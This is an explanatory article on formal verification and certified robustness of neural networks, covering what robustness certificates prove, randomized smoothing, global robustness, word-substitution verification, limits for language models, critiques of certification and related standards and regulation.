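*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) reduces the work of producing proofs by analysing a simplified network. It needs one proof that the property holds for the simplified network and another that this network over-approximates the original. It produces these proofs only after a verifier has reported success, so any fast verifier can do the initial search.

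Users of a checked proof don't have to trust the verifier, but they still have to trust the checker, or the software that verified the checker, and the program that translated the network and the property into inequalities. If those inequalities describe exact arithmetic, the proof does not cover rounding in the deployed network.

Another approach is to prove the verifier's own code correct, so that individual results need no separate proofs. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* describes this as close to infeasible for a mature verifier, which is a large library that runs on several platforms. It is more realistic for a small certifier, such as one using the Lipschitz method, which only has to compute a safe upper limit on K and compare each margin with √2·K·ε. Users would still have to trust the compiler and the software that checked the code, and trust that the analysed network matches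 the deployed one.

The 2026 competition did not require proofs for positive results. Ladner and colleagues call such a requirement a longer-term goal. Verifiers that give probabilistic guarantees will need a different kind of proof, which researchers have not yet developed.

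## What exactly has been proved when a certificate is issued?

A certificate of local robustness covers one network, one image and one radius. If f is the network, c the image and ε the radius, the verifier has proved that

for every input x with ‖x − c‖∞ ≤ ε, class(f(x)) = class(f(c))

where class(f(x)) is the class with the highest score. Only x varies in this statement. Retraining the network, choosing another image or enlarging the radius calls for a new proof. (The proof also depends on the verifier being free of bugs and on its arithmetic matching the deployed network's.) For the example network, a verifier can prove the statement for the image (1, 0.5) and any radius below 0.5.

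Letting more of the input change also requires a new proof. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* gives the example of a small classifier with nine inputs, trained on breast cancer data. The verifier proved the prediction robust when inputs 1 to 5 and input 8 could each change by up to 0.6, but it found a counterexample once input 7 could change by that much too.

### The certified class can be wrong

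The certified statement does not include the true label. If (1, 0.5) really belonged to class 2, the example network would misclassify it, but the certificate would still be valid and would cover a whole square of inputs that the network assigns to class 1. Similarly, a network that assigns every input to class 1 is robust at every input and for any radius, even though it is useless as a classifier.

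Certified predictions are often wrong. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) tested an ImageNet classifier using randomized smoothing, a method explained below. They could certify 70.06% of the test images at a straight-line radius of 0.14, but only 56.08% of the test images were both certified and correctly classified, so about one in five certified predictions was wrong. Certified accuracy excludes these wrong predictions.

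An image without a certificate may still be robust. In the breast cancer example, the verifier ran out of time on the region where inputs 1 to 5 and input 7 could change, so that region may or may not be robust.

### Checking images as they arrive

A deployed network receives images that nobody has verified. A certificate of radius ε for one image also proves robustness at radius ε − d for any image at a distance d smaller than ε. On the example network, a certificate with radius 0.49 for (1, 0.5) also proves robustness at radius 0.09 for (1, 0.1). But a new photograph will normally be much too far from any certified image for this to work. According to *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024), image spaces also have too many dimensions for a finite set of regions to cover them in practice. Each new image therefore needs its own check.

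An attacker may have altered an image before the verifier checks it. Suppose the attacker changed it by at most ε, and the verifier certifies the altered version at radius ε. The original lies inside the certified region, so the attack did not change the network's prediction, although that prediction may have been wrong from the start.

A large enough attack can produce an input that the network misclassifies but a verifier still certifies. Suppose someone changes (1, 0.5) to (1, −0.3), which is 0.8 away. The example network assigns the new input to class 2, and a verifier can correctly certify that classification at any radius below 0.3. The original input is far outside that region.

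If an attacker can change inputs in only one direction, the check has to cover the opposite direction. An attacker who can only brighten pixels must have started from a darker image, so the region should contain darker images. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that, in text, a defence against inserted words has to cover deletions.

Live checks also need to be fast. The Lipschitz method described earlier suits them because developers can compute the constant once and then compare it with each new margin. In the example network, the margin changes by at most 2 for each unit of distance, whichever ReLUs are on, so any input with a margin above 2ε is robust at radius ε. The margin is 1 at (1, 0.5) and 0.2 at (1, 0.1), which gives the exact limits of 0.5 and 0.1.

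Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, built such a check into the network as an extra class, "abstain", which gets the highest score whenever the margin is too small. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, wrote a certifier of this kind and proved its code correct, after finding bugs in the earlier implementation. Their program computes one bound for each pair of classes in advance, and then needs only the network's scores, not the image.

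An operator can count how many images receive certificates in deployment, but can't tell how many of the certified predictions are correct without the true labels.

### What a test-set figure supports

Papers on certified robustness usually report results as shares of a test set. One of the CIFAR-10 networks described earlier, for example, had a certified accuracy of 66.04% on 10,000 test images at a radius of 2/255. If future images come from the same source, the usual 95% margin of error is

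1.96 × √(0.6604 × 0.3396 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0093

or about 0.9 percentage points. One can therefore expect the network to be correct and certifiable on roughly 65% to 67% of such images, using the same verifier and time limit. With only 100 test images, as in many older experiments, the margin of error would be about 9 points.

This estimate does not apply to photographs from a different kind of camera, to images an attacker picked because the network handles them badly, or to a second network trained in the same way.

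Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how much certified robustness varies between networks trained with different random seeds, which determine things like the starting weights. They trained ten small networks on MNIST and ten more to detect frost in pictures of the surface of Mars, changing only the seed within each group. Training stopped once a network reached 99.4% test accuracy on MNIST or 84% on the Mars pictures. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the same 100 test images for each network in a group, with a limit of five minutes per image.

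| Images | Radius | Average share certified | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 points |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The networks' accuracies barely differed, with standard deviations of 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 on the Mars pictures.

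The MNIST spread looks smaller when expressed as a change in radius. Between radii of 0.006 and 0.008, the average share certified falls by about 30 points for each 0.001 added to the radius. If the seeds shifted the typical certifiable radius by about 0.001, or a seventh, that would therefore account for a spread of 28.9 points. Some of the spread may also come from timeouts rather than real differences in robustness.

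Le and Cao compare these spreads with the improvements claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness. The largest claimed improvement was 9.85 points, and none of the papers reported confidence intervals. The comparison is a good reason to test several seeds, but it does not show that the improvements were luck, because Le and Cao used ordinary training and networks trained for certification may vary less.

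If someone trains ten networks and keeps the best, its certificates are as valid as any others, but its test-set score is probably too high, because it was chosen partly for its luck on those images. Le and Cao checked this by splitting the 100 images into halves. On MNIST, the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with correlations of at least 0.966. On the Mars pictures, the correlation fell as low as 0.311. Most of the spreads in the Mars scores are close to the 5 or so points that chance could produce with 100 images, which may explain the weaker agreement. A fresh set of images would give a fairer score for the chosen network.

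### Why no useful classifier is robust around every input

Suppose a classifier gives input a class 1 and input b class 2, and every point on the straight line between them is a possible input. For any radius ε above zero, we can divide the line into steps no longer than ε. The class must change between the two ends of at least one step. Those two inputs are within ε of each other, so the classifier is not robust at radius ε around either of them.

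Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove this and illustrate it with a one-input classifier. Its training points are 0, 0.3 and 0.4 for one class and 0.7 and 1 for the other. The classifier switches class at about 0.6946. It is robust at 0.7 for radii below about 0.0054, but it is not robust at the switching point for any radius.

Storing brightness as whole numbers does not avoid the problem. Any image can still be changed into any other one brightness step at a time, and if the two images have different classes, the class must change at some step. A classifier could be robust everywhere if its possible inputs formed separate groups more than ε apart, with one class per group. Nobody knows how to define the set of meaningful photographs precisely enough to check whether it has such gaps.

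The proof rules out inferring robustness around all inputs from certificates for selected images. Izza and Marques-Silva also argue that certification is futile and that local robustness results in verification competitions are necessarily incorrect, but this does not follow. On the example network, the two classes tie at (1, 0), so robustness fails there at every radius. The certificate for (1, 0.5) at radius 0.4 is still true, because its region does not contain (1, 0).

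### Global properties that can hold

A classifier that may abstain can satisfy a weaker global property. If it answers only when it can certify the input at radius ε/2, then any two inputs that receive different answers are more than ε apart. Otherwise, their midpoint would lie in both certified regions and would need to have both classes. Leino and colleagues define global robustness this way. A network that always abstains also satisfies this definition, so the share of inputs that receive an answer matters too.

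Another option is to require robustness only where the network is confident. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen measure confidence by the margin between the predicted class's score and the next highest score. They look for the smallest threshold above which no permitted change alters the class. For changes of up to ε, the threshold for class 1 on the example network is 2ε. A permitted change can move an input with a slightly smaller margin, such as (1, 0.99ε), into class 2.

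The tool VHAGaR uses mixed-integer programming to search over all inputs and all permitted changes. In one test on a digit classifier, the question was when blackening a 3 × 3 square at the centre of the image could turn a 2 into a 3. VHAGaR found the exact threshold within three hours. Estimates from sampled images were only about a third as high, so relying on them would have meant treating some vulnerable inputs as safe. But VHAGaR also considers images of meaningless noise, which can make the threshold higher than real digits would need.

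These properties are harder to verify than local robustness because the original input can vary as well as the altered one. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) runs two copies of the network side by side in Marabou and measures confidence by the probability of the predicted class. The method works only for networks with two to five outputs.

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, reached larger networks by using a pair of zonotopes that share error terms. For a single input between 0 and 1 and a maximum change of 0.1, the pair is

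x = 0.5 + 0.45·e1 + 0.05·e2

y = 0.5 + 0.45·e1 + 0.05·e3

Both x and y can take any value from 0 to 1, but their difference, 0.05·(e2 − e3), is never more than 0.1 in size. The verifier propagates both zonotopes through the network and keeps a third one for the difference between them. The third zonotope helps because two separate ranges can be wide even when the values in each pair stay close. For example, with two inputs between 0 and 1, ReLU(x1 − x2) can be anything from 0 to 1, but if each input changes by at most 0.1, the output changes by at most 0.2.

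If the bounds are inconclusive, the verifier splits the range of an error term. It doesn't split the input range in the usual way because that could miss pairs of inputs that lie on opposite sides of the cut.

Athavale and colleagues tested two properties. The one-sided version forbids any change of class if the network is confident about the first input. The two-sided version forbids it only if the network is confident about both. Suppose that a small change turns "dog" at 95% into "cat" at 60%. With a threshold of 80%, this violates the one-sided property but not the two-sided one. The two-sided version makes sense if people review all low-confidence predictions. A selection of the results, with a limit of two hours:

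| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | Largest change | Confidence above | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle detection | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 80% | Timeout | Proved in 58 seconds |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 70% | Proved in 6,742 seconds | Proved in 6,355 seconds |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 60% | Proved in 1.4 seconds | Proved in 11 seconds |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 90% | Timeout | Proved in 11 seconds |
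| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 60% | Out of memory | Counterexample in 11 seconds |

The counterexample in the last row also violates the one-sided property, since that property forbids everything the two-sided one does.

A global robustness proof that covers only inputs classified with more than 99% confidence is empty if the network never reaches that confidence. Athavale and colleagues found inputs that reached the required confidence for every network except ACAS Xu. None of their networks classifies images. For now, global verification is most useful for small networks that process sensor data, when nobody can list the inputs in advance.

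### Guarantees for a vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing, which Zargarbashi and colleagues credit to Cohen and colleagues (2019), gives a guarantee for large networks without analysing their internal calculations. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common class. The certificate applies to this vote, not to a single run of the network.

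An earlier section showed that random samples can easily miss a counterexample. Smoothing avoids this problem because two nearby images have largely the same noisy copies. The share of votes for a class therefore changes slowly between them, whatever the network does. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and a class wins a share p of all possible votes, its share at any image within straight-line distance r is at least

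Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The class keeps a majority as long as r is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, this radius is about 0.64. At r = 0.25, the class still wins at least 78% of the votes.

Nobody can calculate p exactly, so the method estimates a lower bound from samples. Even if all the sampled copies agree, the sample size limits the radius. With σ = 0.5 and 99.9% confidence, 100 agreeing copies give a radius of about 0.75, and 1,950 give about 1.35. The remaining 0.1% is the chance that the estimated bound is above p. It applies to each image separately, and an attacker can't raise it by choosing a difficult image, provided that the noise is fresh each time.

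The main drawback of randomized smoothing is the number of times the network must be run. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, report that each image typically requires tens of thousands of runs. The network often also needs training on noisy images, which can lower its accuracy on clean ones. The method Lin and colleagues propose replaces most of the sampling with calculations on the network's output probabilities, which reduces the computation per image nearly tenfold on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

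Smoothing is better when straight-line distance is a suitable measure of change and the network is either too large for exact verification or available only through an online service. A deterministic verifier is better for a small network when even a small probability of failure is unacceptable.

### Guarantees that hold on average

Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the cost further by allowing a limited share of false approvals. Their method replaces most of the smoothing votes with one quick test, which adds noise to the image once and approves the prediction if the network's score is above a threshold. To set the threshold, they use conformal risk control, a statistical method that limits the average error on future data:

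1. Collect a few hundred unlabelled images from the same source as the future ones.
2. Run the full smoothing certificate on each. The quick test can make a false approval only on images that fail it.
3. Add noise to each image and choose the lowest threshold at which the quick test approves few enough of the images that failed.

For a 5% limit on false approvals, the rate allowed in step 3 must be well below 5%, because an attacker can also push up the score. The formula for votes gives the corrected level, Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ), which is 1.6% when σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25. The method also adds one to the count as a precaution, so with 500 images it allows seven false approvals. At r = 0.75 the corrected level is about 0.08%, and even zero false approvals among 500 images would not meet it. Using more images, or more noisy runs on each image, can make such radii possible.

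On ImageNet at radius 0.14, the three options compare as follows:

| Method | Share of images approved | Network runs per image |
|---|---|---|
| Full smoothing | 70.06% | 2,000 |
| Quick test alone | 56.11% | 51 |
| Quick test, then full smoothing if it fails | 72.35% | 829 on average |

Fifty of the 51 runs determine the class, and the other determines whether it is approved. The combined method approves more images than full smoothing partly because it allows some false approvals. The measured rate of false approvals was 2.29%, below the 5% limit.

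The 5% limit on false approvals is a share of all images, including those the test rejects. If the test approves 56% of images, up to 9% of the approved ones could be false approvals without breaking the guarantee, and these could all belong to one rare class. The limit also applies to the average over possible calibration sets, so the rate for a particular set can exceed it. In one experiment, the measured rate was 5.79%.

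An average guarantee is reasonable for checking a large dataset or monitoring a busy service, where a few false approvals do little harm. It is a poor choice if one false approval could be disastrous, or if attackers can choose which images to alter. They could target the classes where the quick test is weakest, and the calibration images would then no longer represent what the network receives. In those cases each image needs its own certificate, from full smoothing or from a deterministic verifier.

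## Does a small pixel distance capture the changes that matter?

A certificate covers every image in its region, but someone has to choose the distance measure and radius that define that region. A poor choice can leave out harmless changes or include ones that should alter the network's output.

With the maximum-change distance, adding a single white dot to a black background counts as the largest possible change. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the dot changes one pixel by 1, so a region that includes this change needs a radius of 1 and therefore contains every possible image. Even at a radius of 0.5, no network can be robust around images of two different classes, because a grey image with every pixel at 0.5 lies within both regions and would have to be assigned both classes.

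Other distances have different problems. The table compares four changes to a 28 × 28 pixel image of a digit. The last two involve a white vertical stroke, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall.

| Change | Maximum change | Straight-line distance | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One black pixel turns white | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every pixel changes by 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 784 |
| The stroke moves one pixel sideways | 1 | 6.3 | 40 |
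| The stroke disappears | 1 | 4.5 | 20 |

Moving a digit 1 sideways leaves it just as readable, but changes more pixels than erasing it and puts the image farther from the original in straight-line distance. The largest change to any single pixel is the same in both cases.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, which changed the image by a straight-line distance of 19. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible. A network should assign the noisy image the same label as the original and the pineapple image a different one, but any round region centred on the original that contains one of these altered images also contains the other.

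They also explain why nobody can expect to find a perfect distance, one under which every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. We could then classify a new image by comparing it with one labelled example per class and copying the label of the nearest. Finding such a distance is therefore as hard as classifying images perfectly.

### When the true class changes inside the region

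If a region includes an image whose true class differs from the original's, a certificate for that region proves that the network misclassifies that image. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) showed that this happens with MNIST digits, and Tramèr and colleagues then tested it on a certified network.

At a radius of 0.4, an edit can fade a white stroke from 1 to 0.6 and add a new stroke with a brightness of 0.4 to the black background. Tramèr and colleagues used a program to make such edits to 100 test digits. For each one, the program found the closest training image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and used it to guide the changes. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them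 agreed on a new label.

| Method | Radius | People saw a different digit |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand | 0.3 | 26% |
| Program | 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand | 0.4 | 88% |

The certified network had a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. On the program's 100 images for that radius, it gave the original label 96% of the time, consistent with the proof, but agreed with the people only 63% of the time. On the images edited by hand, it agreed with them 12% of the time, close to the 10% expected from random guessing among ten digits. Tramèr and colleagues describe this as breaking a certified defence, though they accept that the proof is correct.

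A network that is robust over the whole region must get every such image wrong, so these results follow from the choice of radius. More surprisingly, the damage extends beyond the training radius. A network trained on attacked images at radius 0.2 did worse than an ordinary network on altered digits at radius 0.3 and above.

Such a network can still do well on the usual test set because MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so ambiguous shapes between two digits rarely appear. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits made networks agree with people more often, but those trained for large radii still did worse than an ordinary network.

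Interval training reaches a certified accuracy of 94% on MNIST at radius 0.3. If people can turn about 26% of digits into other digits within that radius, at least 20% of test digits have a certificate that covers an image of another digit. This estimate is rough because it relies on a small sample of edited digits, but it suggests that raising certified accuracy further at this radius would not be an improvement.

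The radii verifiers usually use for colour photographs, such as 2/255 or 8/255 on CIFAR-10, are probably safer. Tramèr and colleagues cite one study in which changes of up to 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, and another in which 16/255 was enough to make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain. At the usual radii, a certificate is more likely to leave out harmless changes, such as shifting the picture slightly, than to include a change that alters its class.

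### Rotation and camera movement

A verifier can cover larger changes if it starts from a set that describes them. For rotation, the angle alone determines the change. Each pixel of the rotated image is a weighted average of nearby pixels in the original. Singh and colleagues applied interval arithmetic to this calculation to bound the value of every pixel over a range of angles, and gave the resulting box to DeepPoly.

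They tested one image of a 3 on a network with 610 hidden units. Each pixel could first change by up to 0.001, and the image could then rotate by any angle from −45 to 65 degrees. They divided the range of angles into parts and represented each part with a box, which gives a range of values for each pixel. To make a box more accurate, they divided its part into smaller slices, computed the pixel ranges for each slice, and took the smallest box that contained them all.

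| Parts | Slices per part | Total time | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 seconds | No |
| 1 | 10,000 | 24 seconds | No |
| 220 | 1 | 5 minutes 52 seconds | No |
| 220 | 300 | 7 minutes 59 seconds | Yes |

The second attempt computed the pixel ranges quite accurately but still failed. A box treats the pixels as independent, so a single box for all angles includes an image in which every pixel has the highest value it reaches at any angle. That image looks like a 3 smeared across 110 degrees. When the range is split into 220 parts, each box covers only half a degree.

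This was the first proof of its kind, and it covers every angle in the range, which testing individual angles can't do. But it took eight minutes for one small image of a digit, and allowing a second kind of change, such as resizing, would multiply the number of parts.

Camera movement is similar, since the camera's position determines every pixel. The verification competition includes a problem set on camera movement, MetaRoom, which has 100 networks of up to 7.4 million parameters. According to Ladner and colleagues, 5,376 inputs vary in these problems, which suggests that the problems specify a range for each pixel rather than for the camera's position. If so, the boxes also include many images that no camera movement could produce.

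### Sets produced by a generative model

There is no simple formula for how each pixel changes when a car ahead moves closer or the lighting changes, but a generative model can learn to produce such images from a few numbers. If a verifier treats the generator and the network under test as one long network, the input set only has to cover those numbers.

The competition's cGAN set does this with images of a vehicle on the road. The generator takes the distance to the vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings. A second network uses the generated image to estimate the distance. The verifier has to prove that, when these five inputs vary within small ranges, the estimate stays within a slightly wider range around the true distance. The combined networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters.

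Another set, LinearizeNN, tests a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The set's inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that describe the surroundings.

With four or five inputs, a verifier can split the input ranges, which is impractical with thousands of pixels. The images in the set also come from the generator, so they should look more like camera images than an arbitrary point in a pixel box. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it doesn't cover fog if the generator never learned to draw it. The verifier also has to carry bounds through the generator, which may be larger than the network being checked.

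### Replacing words

Text has no equivalent of a slightly brighter pixel, so researchers usually define the region by listing substitutes for each word. *S-GBT* (2026) gives the standard definition. If S(w) is the list of substitutes for the word w, the region around a sentence w1, …, wN is

all sentences w1′, …, wN′ in which each wi′ is either wi or a word in S(wi)

A text classifier is robust if it gives all of these sentences the same label.

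The lists of substitutes come from word vectors, which are the numbers a language network uses to represent each word. Words used in similar ways tend to have similar vectors. "Good" and "bad" appear in similar sentences, so their vectors can be close despite their opposite meanings, and distance can be misleading here too. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) used vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together and push opposites apart, and took the eight nearest neighbours of each word. It then dropped any substitute that lowered the sentence's log-likelihood, as estimated by a language model, by more than 5, which makes the sentence more than about 150 times less likely. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) used a similar filter.

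If each of 32 words has up to eight substitutes, the region can contain 9^32 sentences, or about 3 × 10^30. Instead of checking each sentence, a verifier can put one box per word around the vectors of that word and its substitutes. Together, the 32 boxes cover every combination.

Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, and a word and its two substitutes are at (1, 0.4), (0.6, 0.2) and (1.4, 0.9). If the network computes the first coordinate minus the second, the results are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5. The box allows any first coordinate from 0.6 to 1.4 and any second coordinate from 0.2 to 0.9, so its lower bound is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3. The convex hull, the smallest convex shape around the three points, is tighter. A weighted sum over the hull is always lowest at one of the words, so here the hull gives the exact minimum, 0.4.

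*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* discusses a seemingly simpler approach, which gives a word and all its substitutes the same vector so that the network can't tell them apart. This could also give the same vector to words with very different meanings, because each substitute has substitutes of its own and a chain of small steps could connect them.

Even a perfect result on this region would not cover most of the ways to rephrase a sentence. *When to Trust AI* (2023), a survey, describes experiments in which models trained with intervals to resist word substitutions still failed when the syntax or meaning changed. Negation and sarcasm are typical difficulties. Inserting "not" changes the right answer, but a network that has learned to ignore small changes might ignore that one too.

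### How far this reaches for language models

Set propagation works on small text classifiers but not yet on a complete large language model. Two obstacles are the number of parameters and the length of the text.

Recurrent language models read a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, updating a list of numbers called the state. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) tested bounds on such models by letting only one token's vector change and measuring the largest provable radius when that token came 1, 16, 128, 512 or 1,024 steps before the answer.

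On two older designs, GRU and LSTM, the radius provable with boxes shrank sharply as the distance grew. With zonotopes, the provable radius at 1,024 steps was at least a tenth of the one-step radius on only 24% of the LSTM documents and none of the GRU ones. Zonotopes also became slower. On the GRU, they took 0.09 seconds at 16 steps and 8.3 seconds at 1,024.

Boxes didn't collapse on Mamba or a related model. These models multiply each number in the state by its own nonnegative factor at every step, so effects of opposite sign can't cancel in that part of the calculation, and boxes lose little when nothing cancels. On the related model at 512 steps, the radius from zonotopes was within 1% of the radius from boxes, or larger, on only 54% of documents. Designing a model to suit boxes may therefore help more than using a more elaborate shape.

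Most large language models are transformers, which pose a different problem. For each token, a part of the network called an attention head assigns weights to the tokens in the text. These weights are never negative and always add up to 1, but bounding each weight with a separate interval discards the information about their sum. Suppose the weights of three tokens lie in [0.45, 0.7], [0.25, 0.5] and [0.15, 0.4]. The intervals alone allow the second weight to exceed the first by up to 0.05. But because the weights add up to 1, and the first is at least 0.45 and the third at least 0.15, the second can be at most 0.4, so it is always smaller than the first.

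Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, built this constraint into a more general kind of zonotope, which also keeps products of error terms. They applied it to GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. Much of their work concerns single attention heads, including two in the first layer that earlier research had found to attend to repeated names. When every coordinate of every token could change by up to 0.0005, they could prove that one of these heads kept its main target in all 60 test sentences, but could prove this for the other head in only one sentence.

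Zhang and colleagues also report results for the whole of GPT-2 small, but only for radii of 0.001 to 0.002. These are 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the region contains no sentence with even one word replaced. Across several layers, the method also estimates part of its error from samples and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. A sampled estimate can miss the largest error, so a proof that depends on one is weaker than the other proofs described here, although Zhang and colleagues call all their results sound and attacks found no counterexample in 450 tests. On a version with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1% of cases, while attacks failed in 90.9%, and each sample took about 45 minutes.

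Covering real word substitutions requires much larger sets. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) use the convex hull of each word and its synonyms, but they say that verifiers do not yet scale to the full model with such sets. They instead verified single layers, to check whether the simpler networks used to interpret a language model stay close to the parts they stand in for. They built each layer's input set around values observed in test sentences rather than propagating the original set through the earlier layers.

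They propose joining these results into a proof for the whole model. Each block would get its own box of inputs, and the verifier would check that everything one block can produce lies inside the next block's box. At one layer of GPT-2, the boxes were about five times too small for this. They also suggest retraining parts of the model, because larger boxes would loosen the bounds.

Replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next word in 21% of Ladner and Althoff's tests. Even a better verifier could not prove that the next word stays the same in those cases. The next word may not need to stay the same, because a sentence can often continue in several good ways. Before verifying a model that writes text, someone has to decide which property is worth proving.

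### Is a narrow guarantee worth having?

Critics of certification mostly accept the proofs but worry about what people conclude from them. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that today's certificates may provide "security theater" instead of security. An attacker needs only one change that works, and that change can lie outside the certified region.

An attacker could choose a change that is small by one distance but too large for a certificate that uses another. A certificate for a digit image with a straight-line radius of 1 doesn't cover changing every pixel by 0.04, because 784 such changes add up to a straight-line distance of 1.12. A certificate for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel doesn't cover changing only one pixel by 0.2. Rotating the image can change it by more than either certificate allows.

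Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers. An attacker who knows that an image is robust up to some radius can skip the search within that radius and start just beyond it. The researchers therefore recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. They also worry that the word "guarantee" will lead organisations to neglect other defences, especially since an image that an attacker has already altered can also have a certificate.

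Cullen and colleagues also present the defence that a partial improvement in security is still an improvement, and that certification is a research field whose results are meant for specialists, who know what the radius means. They reply that other people will rely on the results without knowing this. That is a prediction about how users behave, and they say it needs study.

Both sides can be right, because they have different uses in mind. Someone who uploads an image to a website can change it in any way, so a certificate against small pixel changes rules out only one kind of attack. That still has some value, since such changes are easy to compute and hard for people to see, but it is not enough to make a system secure.

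The argument for certificates is stronger when there is no attacker and the region describes a physical limit. If a sensor is accurate to within 2%, the true value lies in a known range around the measured one, and a box is the natural way to combine the ranges of several such sensors. The competition includes a set of problems of this kind from Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker. Its networks estimate a component's remaining service life from a series of sensor readings. In the robustness problems, between 2 and 16 readings can change by 5% to 40%.

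The radius must be chosen carefully for random noise, which often has no firm limit. Suppose that the noise on each pixel of a digit image follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02. With a radius of 0.06, or three standard deviations, about 88% of noisy images fall outside the region, because an image is outside if even one of its 784 pixels changes by more than the radius. With a radius of 0.1, only about one in 2,200 does. A certificate at the larger radius therefore covers nearly all the noisy images, while one at the smaller radius covers few of them.

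### Standards and regulation

An international standard covers how to produce this kind of evidence. Part 2 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, numbered 24029-2 and in force since August 2023, describes how to select, apply and manage formal methods, which use mathematical proofs to establish how a system behaves. Its stated scope covers methodology and includes no required distance or radius. BSI, the British standards body, lists its own edition as current.

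Aviation has gone further towards using such proofs for approval. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) worked with Collins Aerospace to examine how formal methods could support "learning assurance", the part of EASA's plans for AI that deals with showing that a trained system is fit for use. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes the project, whose test case was a network that estimates remaining service life, like those in the competition. The project's April 2023 report identified formal methods as an efficient way to meet some of the agency's certification objectives, according to EASA's *The research objectives and expected outcome*.

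That second document belongs to a later project, which covered the robustness of machine learning more broadly. Its three test cases were speech recognition for air traffic control, collision avoidance for drones with ACAS Xu, and inspecting aircraft from images. Early findings went into the second issue of EASA's concept paper on AI, and the agency says the final report will support its rulemaking on AI. In these documents, formal proof is one way for a manufacturer to show that it meets an objective.

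The EU's AI Act is more general. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of robustness and, where appropriate, to include measures against adversarial examples. It does not require a formal proof or specify a distance. A developer could offer certificates as part of the evidence of robustness, but would still have to explain why the chosen region matches the changes the system will encounter in use.
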